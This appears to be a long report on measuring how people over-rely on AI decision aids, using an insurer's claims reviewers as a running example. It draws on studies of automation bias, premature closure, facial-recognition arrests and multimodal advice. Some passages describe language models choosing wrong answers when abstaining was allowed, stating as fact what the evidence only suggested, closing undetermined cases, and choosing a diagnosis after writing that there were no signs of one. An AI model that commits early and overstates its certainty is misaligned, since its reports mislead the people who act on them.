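Everyone in the test should see the same recommendation for the same claim. If the insurer updates the aid halfway through, it can't tell whether a change in the results came from the reviewers or the advice. A language model may also give different answers to the same question. Mishra and colleagues avoided this by generating all the advice before the experiment, and they made it correct for exactly 75% of the cars.

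Most research does not study people doing their ordinary jobs. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic assistance and found that 206 took place in a laboratory or used artificial cases. The median trial had 89 people making 28 decisions each. An aid that is wrong 5% of the time would make one or two errors in 28 decisions.

An insurer needs to test its own staff to find out how many errors they miss. Researchers can recruit members of the public online quickly and use them to study how people generally respond to advice, but claims staff know more about claims and also have a queue to clear and a supervisor who reads their overrides. The test should therefore include the usual forms and deadlines. If overriding takes one click in the test but a written justification at work, staff will probably override more often in the test than they normally do.

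### Decisions with and without the aid

To learn what the aid changes, the insurer needs to know what reviewers would have decided without it. One way is to have them judge each claim before seeing the aid's recommendation, then let them revise their answer. This shows which decisions the advice changed. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), researchers call this the judge-advisor framework. They first used it to study advice from other people. Schemmer and colleagues argue that without a first answer, nobody can tell whether a person recognised good advice or would have reached the same conclusion anyway.

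However, asking people to answer before they see the advice also changes the behaviour under study. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that people may anchor on their own first answer, and that many workplaces have no such step. In the claims office, it also forces reviewers to read the file before they see the advice. This removes much of the temptation to stop early, which the insurer wanted to measure.

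The alternative is to show the advice from the start, as the office does, and have other reviewers decide the same claims without it. Half the reviewers could have the aid for the first hundred claims and the other half for the second hundred. If unaided reviewers get 10 of the 50 seeded claims wrong and aided reviewers get 28 wrong, the aid accounts for a net 18 of those 28 errors. This comparison shows the average effect of the advice but not which individual decisions it changed. It suits an insurer that wants to know how its current process performs, but finding out why reviewers change their minds requires recording their answers before they see the advice.

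### Scores for reliance

The simplest scores measure how often people follow the aid, regardless of whether its advice is right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the *agreement fraction* as the share of all decisions that match the aid's, and the *switch fraction* as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the aid's answer.

Schemmer and colleagues use two scores that do, and both require a first answer from the person:

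- *Relative AI reliance* covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the aid was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers cases where the person was right at first and the aid was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Suppose a reviewer is wrong at first on 100 claims that the aid gets right, and switches to the aid's answer on 70 of them, so relative AI reliance is 0.70. On another 50 claims, the aid is wrong. The reviewer is right at first on 40 of these and keeps 30 of those answers, so relative self-reliance is 0.75. On the other 10, the reviewer and the aid made the same mistake. If the reviewer leaves those answers unchanged, 20 of the aid's errors get through, but relative self-reliance reflects only the 10 where the reviewer switched from a right answer to a wrong one. That is reasonable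 when studying the aid's influence, but an insurer counting wrong payments needs to include all 20.

In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment with 199 people, highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39% (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance was 72% without the highlighting and 69% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations listing important features, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation at all. Reporting only relative AI reliance would have hidden the lower self-reliance.

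*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes three main approaches to measuring appropriate reliance and finds limited research on whether they are valid across fields. The terminology is not settled either. When a person abandons a wrong answer for the aid's right one, the switch may be labelled "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" or "beneficial over-reliance", depending on the scheme. Comparing studies therefore requires checking what each score counts.

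Schoeffer and colleagues' method does not require people to answer before they see the AI's advice. They express each of the four outcomes of an aided decision as a share of all decisions. They also propose a score for the quality of reliance, *Q*, which runs from 0, for the lowest accuracy possible given how often a person follows the AI's advice, to 1, for the highest.

*Q* can be misleading when people follow the aid at different rates. With the claims aid, a reviewer who overrides half of all recommendations at random would score about 0.5, and one who overrides a tenth at random would score about 0.1, even though neither can tell good advice from bad. Comparing the four counts is safer.

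### Signal detection

Signal detection theory was made for separating these two things: how well people tell a signal from noise, and how readily they report one. Here the signal is an error by the aid, and an override is a report that the reviewer has detected one. Overriding wrong advice is a hit, and overriding right advice is a false alarm. If *H* is the share of wrong advice that a reviewer overrides and *F* is the share of right advice, the measure of discrimination is

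*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The imaginary reviewer who overrode 40 claims at random overrode 4% of the wrong advice and 4% of the right advice, so *d*′ is zero. A higher *d*′ means that overrides are better aimed.

The same two rates give the *criterion*, −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], which measures how much evidence a reviewer requires before overriding the aid. Requiring a written justification for each override should raise the criterion, and showing the plumber's report more clearly should raise *d*′.

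The formula assumes that the evidence of error follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right advice and one for wrong. It also fails when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, which often happens when a test includes only a few errors. Analysts usually adjust such rates slightly, but the result depends heavily on the adjustment. Pooling many reviewers avoids most of these extremes but hides differences between reviewers.

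### Why accuracy can rise while more errors get through

Suppose the insurer tests two versions of its screen. Group 1 uses the old one, follows 90% of right advice and overrides 44% of wrong advice. Group 2 uses a new one, follows 95% of right advice and overrides 30% of wrong advice. Applied to 1,000 claims with 50 wrong recommendations, those rates give the following averages:

| Group | Right advice followed | Right advice overridden | Wrong advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions | *d*′ |
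|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 855 | 95 | 28 | 22 | 877 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 902.5 | 47.5 | 35 | 15 | 917.5 | 1.12 |

With the new screen, missed errors rise from 28 to 35, but correct decisions also rise, from 877 to about 917, so a manager who looked only at accuracy would adopt it as a safeguard. Discrimination has hardly changed, while the criterion has risen from 0.72 to 1.08. The screen has made reviewers follow more advice, both right and wrong. Because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, the gain from following more right advice far exceeds the loss from following more wrong advice.

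Schoeffer and colleagues prove the general result. If a person can't tell right advice from wrong at all, follows a share *A* of it, and the aid is right with probability *r*, then expected accuracy is

(1 − *r*) + (2*r* − 1)*A*

For the claims aid, this is 5% plus 90% of *A*. A reviewer who blindly follows 90% of recommendations will be right 86% of the time, and one who follows them all will be right 95% of the time. Blind adherence raises accuracy whenever the aid is right more than half the time.

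The used-car experiment produced the same pattern with real people. They made correct decisions 61.8% of the time with the plainest display and 66.9% with the fullest, but the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%.

The seeded error rate can change which group is more accurate. If the aid were wrong on half the claims and the groups behaved as before, group 1 would be right 67% of the time and group 2 62.5%. Group 1 is more accurate whenever the aid is wrong on more than about 26% of claims. An insurer that tests with raised error rates should therefore measure the two rates separately and apply them to the normal mix of claims. This assumes that reviewers would behave the same way on the normal mix.

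Group 2 misses more errors than group 1 but can still lose less overall. Suppose all the recommendations are to pay, and the losses are the ones used earlier. The loss is 100 for a missed error, 10 for the work of a warranted override, and 30 for a needless override, which is the same 10 plus 20 for the wrong refusal. Group 1 then loses 5,870 and group 2 loses 5,075. Always following the aid would lose 5,000, so in both groups the overrides add more loss than they prevent. Group 1 would do better than group 2 only if the loss from a missed error were more than about 214.

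*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) divides such losses into two parts by comparing people with a rational decision-maker facing the same task. One part comes from following the aid too much or too little, and the other from failing to tell cases apart. In the claims example, an ideal reviewer with a *d*′ of 1.1 would override only about 20 claims in 1,000 and lose a little under 4,800. Group 1 therefore loses about 1,100 by overriding too readily. Most of the remaining loss comes from reviewers failing to tell cases apart, and changing how readily they override can't remove it.

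### Testing over months of use

Reviewers may treat an aid differently after three months than when it is new to them. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed examined whether effects changed with repeated exposure or persisted after the aid was removed. They used an AI research tool, Elicit, to find and classify the trials. Wang then checked its output and corrected 36 of its entries on this question.

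They recommend estimating four effects. In an invented example, four groups of reviewers each decide 1,000 claims in the third month. Reviewers who have never had the aid get 870 right, those who first receive it that month get 900, those who have had it throughout get 920, and those who had it until then but have just lost it get 855.

| Effect | Comparison in the third month | Correct decisions |
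|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use of the aid against no aid | +30 |
| Habituation | Use throughout against first use | +20 |
| Global | Use throughout against no aid | +50 |
| Skilling | Aid just removed against never had it | −15 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A negative immediate effect followed by a positive habituation effect suggests that people need practice before they use the aid on real cases. A negative skilling effect suggests that using the aid has weakened their own judgement.

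Wang and Baiocchi suggest that a positive immediate effect followed by negative habituation could mean either growing over-reliance or a growing tendency to ignore the aid. They recommend interviews to find out which. But in their mathematical model of growing automation bias, people follow more advice, right or wrong, and this improves accuracy as long as the aid is right more than half the time. The 20 extra correct decisions in the example could therefore come from reviewers who have stopped checking. The insurer should calculate all four effects for missed errors and needless overrides as well as for accuracy.

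To estimate them, Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge* trial. It randomly assigns people to have the aid throughout, never have it, or start or stop using it on one of several dates. On each date, the researchers can compare new users with experienced users, and people who have just lost the aid with people who never had it. The simplest version needs at least ten people for five periods, but with only one person following each pattern, differences between individuals would overwhelm the results.

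Two cheaper designs provide less of this information. The first gives half the reviewers the aid throughout and the other half no aid. It estimates the global effect more precisely but can't separate its parts. The second switches the aid on and off at random from claim to claim. It needs fewer people, but everyone has the aid only part of the time, so habits develop less than they would in full use.

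Suppose automation bias would eventually raise the share of advice reviewers follow by 20 percentage points if they saw an aid's advice on every claim. In Wang and Baiocchi's model, a long trial that showed them advice from a 95% accurate aid on half the claims would underestimate the aid's effect on overall accuracy by 9 points. It would also underestimate the rise in missed errors, because the share of wrong advice they follow would rise by 10 points in the trial but 20 in full use.

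Removing that bias takes many decision-makers. In simulations where automation bias grew over time, the stepped double wedge needed more than about 175 decision-makers to estimate the global effect more accurately than the claim-by-claim design when habituation was strong, and more than about 3,700 when it was weak. It may still be worth using in smaller trials to separate the immediate, habituation and skilling effects, which the claim-by-claim design can't do without extra assumptions.

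The method also assumes that reviewers don't influence one another. If colleagues discuss the aid's mistakes, the insurer may have to assign whole offices to each pattern, which takes even more people. And it assumes that the aid makes one definite recommendation and stays the same throughout the trial. A language model that adapts to each reviewer's questions and preferences does neither, and Wang and Baiocchi leave measuring its effects to future work.

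## How to tell that people are closing cases too early

The insurer can use seeded errors to measure how many wrong recommendations get through, but not to learn why reviewers missed them. One reviewer who pays for the ruined kitchen floor may never have opened the plumber's report. Another may have opened it but overlooked the date. A third may have noticed the date, decided that plumbers often get dates wrong, and paid anyway. Only the first reviewer closed the case early, and requiring reviewers to open every document would not help the other two.

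To tell these reviewers apart, an investigator has to record how they examine a file as well as what they decide.

### Measures of how people examine a case

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Documents opened | The reviewer never looked at a document | Whether they read what they opened |
| Necessary checks completed | The reviewer stopped before making a check that could have refuted the advice | Whether they understood the result |
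| Time per word or per reading | The reviewer skimmed, or did not slow down at a contradiction | Whether the speed came from skill or from indifference |
| Gaze | Which parts of a page or image the reviewer looked at | Whether they recognised what was there |
| Questions straight after the decision | The reviewer can't report evidence they opened | Whether they missed it or forgot it |
| Alternatives listed | The reviewer considered no other explanation | Whether they were hasty or didn't know of one |

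Poor weighing of evidence has no separate measure, but it is the most likely explanation when someone has made every necessary check, can correctly say what they found, and still decides against the evidence.

Counting every document a person opens can make an efficient reviewer look careless. In experiments with a simulated life-support system, Manzey and colleagues identified in advance which readings were useful for verifying each diagnosis and which of those were strictly necessary. Over three 40-minute blocks with a reliable aid, students learned which readings they needed, so they opened fewer and fewer of the useful ones but kept opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones. The insurer could likewise ask senior assessors to list the documents needed to refute a wrong recommendation in each test claim, and count only those.

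Total time can mislead in the same way. *Check the box!* (2023), an experiment on personnel selection, recorded time, clicks and pages visited at several levels of detail. On the first task, participants made aware that the system could make errors averaged 231 seconds across the levels, against 310 in the control group. But they spent more time on one level's detail pages (74 seconds against 48) and clicked there more often (22 times against 12). Individuals varied widely, so these averages are rough. Still, an investigator who had only the totals would have concluded that the warning made people check less.

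### A misleading finding at the start of a case

Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, measured premature closure through reading speed. They believe their study is the first to measure it directly. Earlier researchers inferred it from signs such as incomplete lists of a patient's problems. In the study, which did not involve AI, 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates diagnosed 12 written cases based on real patients.

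Each case had three versions: one with a misleading finding near the start, one with it near the end, and one without it. A misleading finding was a conspicuous detail associated with the wrong disease. In a case of liver cirrhosis, for example, the researchers expected the misleading finding to lead students to diagnose a recurrence of the patient's prostate cancer. Each student received four cases in each version and never saw the same case twice. The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and students moved on when they were ready. The researchers divided the time spent by the number of words.

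| Misleading finding | Average accuracy (0 to 1) | Share of answers matching the misleading finding | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.490 |
| Late | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.463 |
| Early | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.436 |

An early misleading finding cut students' reading time by 11%, or about 16 seconds on a 300-word case. Reading time fell most for the physical examination, which students read after the history, from 0.486 to 0.410 seconds per word. Being torn between two diagnoses should have slowed them down, so Al Essa and colleagues conclude that students settled on a wrong diagnosis early and put less effort into the rest of the case.

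The late finding misled students almost as often as the early one, without a statistically significant drop in reading time. Students had read most of the case by the time they reached it, so stopping early can't explain most of those errors. But the contrast between early and late findings is less certain than it looks. Their difference in accuracy was not significant, and reading time with a late finding was exactly halfway between those in the other two conditions.

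According to the paper, confirmation bias would also fit the results, because students might have read on quickly to confirm their first idea rather than to test it. The students had instructions to imagine a busy emergency room, work as quickly as possible and remember that "the first impression is often correct", which may have enlarged the effect. The results also come from students reading vignettes, although earlier studies of junior doctors found similar patterns of accuracy and error.

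In *The stories the data can tell*, a commentary on the experiment, Norman (2026) agrees with the original paper that premature closure is a label for how someone reached a wrong diagnosis, not the cause of it. He adds an explanation absent from that paper, which is that students treat the misleading finding as one more piece of clinical information. A program that calculated the probability of each disease from all the findings would also move towards the wrong diagnosis, and Norman reports confirming this with an AI model on the cirrhosis case. The program's answer would be the same wherever the finding appeared in the case, so only the small difference between the effects of early and late findings would be evidence of bias.

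Norman's argument also applies to reading time. Strong evidence at the start of a file makes the rest less likely to change the answer, so even a perfectly rational reader in a hurry might speed up. Faster reading shows that people examined the rest of the case less, but to call this premature, an investigator must also show that the neglected part was worth the time it would have taken to read carefully.

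A recommendation at the top of a claims screen suggests an answer before the reviewer has read anything, as the early misleading finding did, and may speed up reading in the same way. But some of the faster reading would be justified, because the claims aid is right 95% of the time, while the researchers chose their findings to mislead. In a later study of time pressure, Manzey and colleagues found that a decision aid reduced the harm from hurrying only when its advice came after the person's own assessment. The insurer could test its staff by copying the three-version design, with the recommendation at the top of the file, at the end, or left out. It could then compare how long reviewers spend on the documents that contradict the recommendation.

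### People who check everything and still follow wrong advice

In the first of the two experiments by Manzey and colleagues, 42 engineering students had an aid that diagnosed every fault correctly until near the end of its third block, when it gave one wrong diagnosis. The researchers had warned the students to check each diagnosis before acting on it, but 18 followed the wrong one. Of 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

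Only seven of the 18 had skipped a necessary check. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to show that the advice was wrong. Closing the case before doing the necessary checks therefore accounts for fewer than half of these errors.

The students who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right. Both groups had worked at the same pace during the reliable period, so their speed then did not predict who would miss the error. An insurer should therefore compare how long each reviewer spends on contradictory documents with how long they spend on supporting ones, since comparing reviewers with each other mostly shows who reads faster.

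In the second experiment, four students opened every necessary reading but misreported what they had seen when the researchers asked them straight after the decision. Ordinary forgetting is unlikely to explain this, because only four of the 77 students who rejected the wrong advice could not recall all the readings they had checked.

Three of the four who followed the advice remembered the normal nitrogen flow that the aid's diagnosis implied, although the flow had been much lower. Manzey and colleagues attribute such errors to inattention and compare them to failing to notice an object in plain view. They consider confirmation bias unlikely because the students were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted the aid. But confirmation bias would lead students to remember the value that the aid's diagnosis predicted. The students may also have worked out afterwards what the value ought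 to have been, so their answers show that the evidence had not registered but don't establish why.

A claims office could use the same method on copies of closed files. After some decisions, the screen would hide the file and show a question about it, such as what date the plumber gave for the leak. The office should use these questions rarely, because reviewers who expect them will start memorising details they would normally ignore.

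Asking people how much they trust the aid is a poor substitute for recording what they check. Students who saw the aid fail at the start trusted it less, then slowly regained some of that trust as it kept working, but their checking did not decline. They opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for students who saw no failure.

### Whether mental load reduces checking

People have less attention to spare for verification when the work is demanding. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed research on automation bias in healthcare and other fields. They found the bias even in single tasks, typically diagnosis, when verifying the advice was complex, although many researchers had thought it arose mainly when people did several tasks at once. They conclude that the bias appears to depend on mental load, but the evidence is thin because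 few of the studies reported whether it was statistically significant compared with a control group.

The students in Manzey and colleagues' study, who had two side tasks as well as the faults to manage, fit this account. But on the diagnoses that were hardest to verify, checking fell only from 97.6% of the necessary checks to 91.1%, which can't explain why 18 of 42 people followed wrong advice.

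*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reported a different result. In its experiment, neither making the task more complex nor interrupting participants changed how often wrong computer advice led to errors. This may be because a hard case isn't necessarily hard to verify, though the studies don't establish this. If looking up a drug takes the same few clicks for a simple patient as for a complicated one, the complexity of the case needn't make anyone less willing to look.

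In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) measured how much participants checked drug references when prescribing. When the alerts were wrong, fewer participants opened the relevant references than when they had no alerts. Participants who spent a smaller share of their time viewing references made more errors, both by following wrong alerts and by missing dangers the system had not flagged. This is a correlation, so more reading may have prevented errors, or the people who read more may also have been better prescribers.

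### Radiologists who stop searching

Radiologists knew before they had AI that finding one abnormality in an image makes people more likely to miss another, an effect called *satisfaction of search*. The original explanation was that people stop looking once they have found something. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) report in *Satisfaction of search* that tests of this explanation have given mixed results. In their new task, people searched photographs of natural scenes for faint hidden faces. Some scenes contained an easily noticed face, some a faint one and some both. They report evidence that people did stop searching too early.

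A computer prompt can have the same effect as that first discovery. Detection software commonly marks a suspicious area on the image, and a radiologist who has dealt with the mark may feel that the search is over. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which people relied too heavily on such marks, more so when the marks were on the image from the start than when they appeared only after an initial decision.

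Eye tracking can show where the search stopped. If a radiologist never looks at the part of the lung that contains a tumour, the search was incomplete. If they look straight at the tumour and don't report it, they failed to recognise it or judged it harmless.

Recent eye-tracking studies differ on whether AI support makes readers look at more or less of an image. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes that supposedly came from an AI. When a box correctly marked an abnormality, they reached it 1.3 seconds sooner, but they did not stop there. They spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image and looked at 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. In a mammography study that Matsumoto and colleagues cite, readers with AI support looked at less of the breast but were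 more accurate, so looking at less of an image does not prove that the search was worse.

The chest study has two weaknesses. All three radiologists read the images with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, so the longer reading times may partly reflect an unfamiliar task. The researchers also limited their main gaze analysis to correctly boxed abnormalities, where stopping early would have done little harm.

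The accuracy figures for the other images are more worrying. On 12 images, the AI had supposedly missed the abnormality and showed no box. One radiologist found eight of these abnormalities without AI, but only two in the session with boxes. The other two radiologists did slightly better in the session with boxes. The first radiologist was also by far the fastest, and their readings matched the boxes on 95% of images.

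Even so, the radiologist may have searched as before, rather than stopping early, and become less willing to report anything the AI had not marked. They also raised far fewer false alarms on healthy images that had no box, which fits this explanation. Gaze data for the 12 images could help to separate these explanations, but so few images from one reader would not settle the question.

### Arrests on a facial recognition match

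Police use of facial recognition is a documented example outside the laboratory. The software lists people in a photo database who resemble a face in a surveillance image. Police policies generally treat a match as a lead that officers must corroborate. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined 23 US police departments that had kept detailed enough records of their use of the software. Fifteen had arrested people the software identified without any independent evidence connecting those people to the crime, in most cases against the departments' own policies.

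At least eight of the people arrested after such matches were innocent. According to Fortune (2025), which summarised the investigation, police failed to check alibis in six of these cases and to collect key evidence in five. They ignored the suspect's physical characteristics in three and contradictory evidence in two. Unchecked alibis and uncollected evidence are signs that police closed a case too early. Ignoring contradictory evidence is a different failure, because police already have the evidence that should stop them. In New Jersey, for example, police arrested Nijeer Parks although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else.

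Officers may complete a check that provides little evidence. In St Louis, the software suggested Christopher Gatlin as a suspect in an assault. Detectives showed a photo line-up that included Gatlin to the victim, who had a brain injury and remembered almost nothing. The victim first pointed to another man, but a detective steered him towards Gatlin. Even a properly run line-up is weak corroboration after a match. The psychologist Gary Wells told The Washington Post that the software may have picked someone so similar to the culprit that a witness can't tell them apart. The witness then tends to repeat the error, so the file appears to contain two pieces of evidence.

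In another case, police wrongly arrested Jason Vernau after the software correctly identified him as the man in a bank's surveillance video. The bank had sent police footage of the wrong customer. Vernau had cashed a legitimate cheque on the same day as the fraud. Police never checked the time stamp on the transaction, which would have revealed the mistake.

These records show that officers often made arrests without corroboration, but not that the software caused them to skip it. The Post counted departments rather than arrests and made no comparison with cases where police found a suspect by other means. Police also made arrests on weak eyewitness evidence long before they had this software. The eight cases are known because they went wrong, so they can't show how often an uncorroborated match leads to the arrest of an innocent person.

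### Aids that commit too soon

An AI aid can also reach a conclusion before the evidence supports one. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested five language models on 500 questions from MedQA, a collection based on US medical licensing examinations. They removed the correct option from half the questions and told the models they could decline to answer. The models still picked a wrong option on 55–81% of the questions with no correct option. Telling them to abstain unless highly confident reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

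| Model | Wrong option chosen, ordinary instruction | Wrong option chosen, stricter instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% |

Grok 3 improved most, but it also answered fewer of the intact questions correctly. The other four models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on the intact questions, averaged over MedQA and a similar set of African medical questions.

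Examination questions with no right answer are artificial, so Handler and colleagues also tested the models on realistic health conversations. When a question lacked necessary context but contained no sign of danger, the models answered without asking for more information in 73–96% of cases. When the missing context came with signs of an emergency, they failed to respond with suitable caution in 5–36% of cases. Language models judged these answers, and the main judge, GPT-5.4, was also one of the models tested. If the same pattern holds in insurance, the aid will most often fail to ask for missing information when a claim looks routine, and reviewers are probably also most inclined to approve those claims with little scrutiny.

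Bi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, had language models investigate accidents, vehicle defects and server failures by requesting evidence piece by piece. The model could close a case by naming a cause, or leave it open and say what was missing. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the right cause in 84% of cases, but 91% of its answers stated as fact something the evidence only suggested. It closed 17 of the 41 cases that the official investigators had left undetermined.

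Counting correct closures was a poor test of judgement. Some agencies in the collection usually determined a cause and others usually did not, so a rule based only on the agency scored 83%, averaged over the cases that should and should not close. The same could happen in a claims office where most storm claims are straightforward and most theft claims are not. A reviewer who closed every storm claim and queried every theft claim would appear to have good judgement without reading any of them, so the insurer should compare decisions within each type of claim.

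Bi and colleagues therefore also removed the items on which a conclusion rested and checked whether the model still closed the case. For comparison, they removed the same number of other items. Removing the supporting items lowered Gemini's closure rate by only 7 percentage points more than removing other items did. The difference was 26 points for a much smaller model that they had trained on examples of careful investigations.

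The insurer could test its reviewers this way with copies of old claims. Half the reviewers would get a file missing the document that shows when the damage happened, and the other half would get a file missing an irrelevant letter. All of them would see the recommendation "pay" and could ask for more information. If 90% pay when the letter is missing and 85% pay when the crucial document is missing, most reviewers are deciding without regard to whether the crucial document is there.

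## Ambiguous cases and advice drawn from several kinds of data

The right decision on a claim can be unclear even when the file is complete. Advice would be most useful on such claims, but reviewers also have the least to check it against.

### Unclear evidence, conflicting evidence and an unsure aid

Evidence is unclear when nothing in the file strongly supports either decision, as when blurred photographs show a stain that could be a week or a year old. Evidence conflicts when each item is clear but the items support different decisions. For example, sharp photographs might seem to show fresh damage while the plumber's report dates the leak to the month before the policy began. The aid's recommendation is uncertain when the aid gives it a low probability of being right, or gives a different answer each time someone asks.

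An aid can report high confidence about a claim with blurred photographs because the customer's letter is persuasive, and low confidence about one that any plumber would find simple. An office that treats all doubtful claims alike will therefore often handle them wrongly. When the evidence is unclear, rereading the file helps little, so the reviewer should ask for a better photograph or, if there is none, apply the override rule. With the losses used earlier, the reviewer should refuse the claim if there is an even chance that "pay" is wrong, because that is far above the 25% threshold. When the evidence conflicts, there is more reason to keep reading, because at least one item must be wrong or mean something other than it seems to. If only the aid's confidence is low, the reviewer can decide the claim as if there were no recommendation.

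### How a multimodal aid combines its inputs

A multimodal aid takes in several kinds of data and usually returns one recommendation. Combining the inputs is called *fusion*, and Li and Wang describe several ways to do it in their review of AI for thyroid nodules. In decision-level fusion, a separate model makes a prediction from each input, and a rule combines the predictions. In feature concatenation, the system turns each input into a list of numbers, joins the lists and makes one prediction from the result. In cross-attention, the content of one input affects how the system processes another.

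Even averaging, the simplest way to combine inputs, hides whether they agreed. Suppose an aid averages two probabilities that a claim is valid, one from the photographs and one from the letters. If the photographs give 90% and the letters 30%, the average is 60% and the aid recommends "pay". If both give 60%, the reviewer sees the same recommendation. With decision-level fusion, the designers could at least display the separate verdicts. A large model that processes all the inputs together doesn't produce separate verdicts, so someone has to ask it about each modality separately.

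Advice that combines several kinds of data may also depend almost entirely on one of them. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which systems trained on several inputs relied on whichever was easiest to learn from, and sometimes did worse than a system using only the best input. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* describes two deliberately difficult cases of back pain in which the models made the diagnosis suggested by the patient's history but missed another that required the scan. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions*, by contrast, some errors came from overemphasising a prominent image feature and neglecting the clinical context.

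The written answer doesn't always reveal the problem. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) describes a model that looked at a photograph of a retina damaged by diabetes, wrote that it saw no obvious signs of any of the four diseases it could choose from, and then chose one anyway.

Adding inputs doesn't reliably make an aid more accurate. In one study that Li and Wang discuss, a model predicted whether thyroid cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. It scored 0.819 with the images alone and 0.841 with image scores and clinical information combined, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.26). Li and Wang also point out that several pictures from one ultrasound examination are views of a single source. Ten photographs of the same kitchen floor are likewise one kind of data, and a reviewer shouldn't count them as ten pieces of support.

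### Showing people the separate assessments

If fusion hides conflict between modalities, an obvious remedy is to show what the aid concluded from each one. Mishra and colleagues tested this in their used-car experiment. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. Participants had some experience of buying or assessing used cars, but none were professional dealers or appraisers. Each listing had photographs, specifications such as mileage and registration year, and a price.

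The advice came from GPT-5.1, a language model that also reads images. The researchers queried it three times for each car, once with the photographs and price, once with the specifications and price, and once with all three. Every participant saw the answer to the last query, the fused advice. The study used a 2×2 design with four groups of 60. Half the participants also saw the two separate assessments, and half of those who saw them and half of those who didn't were given short written explanations.

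For each person, the photograph and specification assessments agreed on eight cars and conflicted on the other eight. The researchers chose the cars so that the fused advice was right on exactly 75% of each set, which meant that agreement gave no information about whether the advice was right.

| Photographs and specifications | Separate assessments | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden |
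|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Agree | Shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Conflict | Hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Conflict | Shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |

When the assessments agreed, displaying them led people to follow more correct advice but catch a third fewer errors. In a signal detection analysis of these rates, people's ability to tell good advice from bad hardly changed with the display (*d*′ fell from 0.23 to 0.17), but they needed more evidence before overriding advice (the criterion rose from 0.43 to 0.76). When the assessments conflicted, displaying them made almost no difference.

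Mishra and colleagues predicted that the display would help most when the assessments conflicted, because people would see a reason to look again, but the estimate went in the opposite direction. Two more of their four predictions failed. Across all the cars, the separate assessments raised accuracy by only 2.2 percentage points (p = 0.074), and they were not significantly more useful with explanations than without.

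The remaining prediction, that explanations would improve decisions, was narrowly supported. Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16% (p = 0.025 on a one-sided test, which is easier to pass than the usual two-sided one). People who saw explanations followed 74.6% of right advice, compared with 69.9% for those who didn't, and overrode 37.7% of wrong advice, compared with 40.0%. The second difference could be chance. The researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, because they could not detect a difference between the effect on responses to right advice and the effect on responses to wrong advice.

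Always following the fused advice would have given the right answer on 75% of the cars, and none of the four groups did that well. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all decisions and wrong advice in only 9.7%, so anything that made them follow the advice more often was bound to raise their accuracy.

The experiment doesn't establish why people didn't use the conflicts. The display never explained what a conflict meant. Each explanation supported only the assessment from its own modality, and the researchers had barred the fused explanation from including wording that would reveal a disagreement. The photograph assessment also tended to be that the price was reasonable, so people may have learned to discount it. The researchers didn't record whether people looked at the separate assessments, so some may not have.

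Other limits affect how far the result applies elsewhere. Participants received no feedback, so they couldn't learn whether agreement was informative. Each saw only four wrong recommendations, drawn from a pool of eight for agreeing cars and eight for conflicting ones, so a few unusual cars could have a large effect on the rates. People also overrode wrong advice more often on conflicting cars even when they couldn't see the conflict (46.2% against 37.5%). The cars themselves may have looked suspicious, but with so few cars the evidence is weak. Most importantly, the researchers deliberately made agreement uninformative. In a working system it may well be informative, and people would then be partly right to be reassured by it.

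Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, which would avoid the false reassurance. They have not tested this. Regular users might soon learn that a screen without separate assessments means the modalities agreed, and be reassured by that.

### Why agreement can mislead

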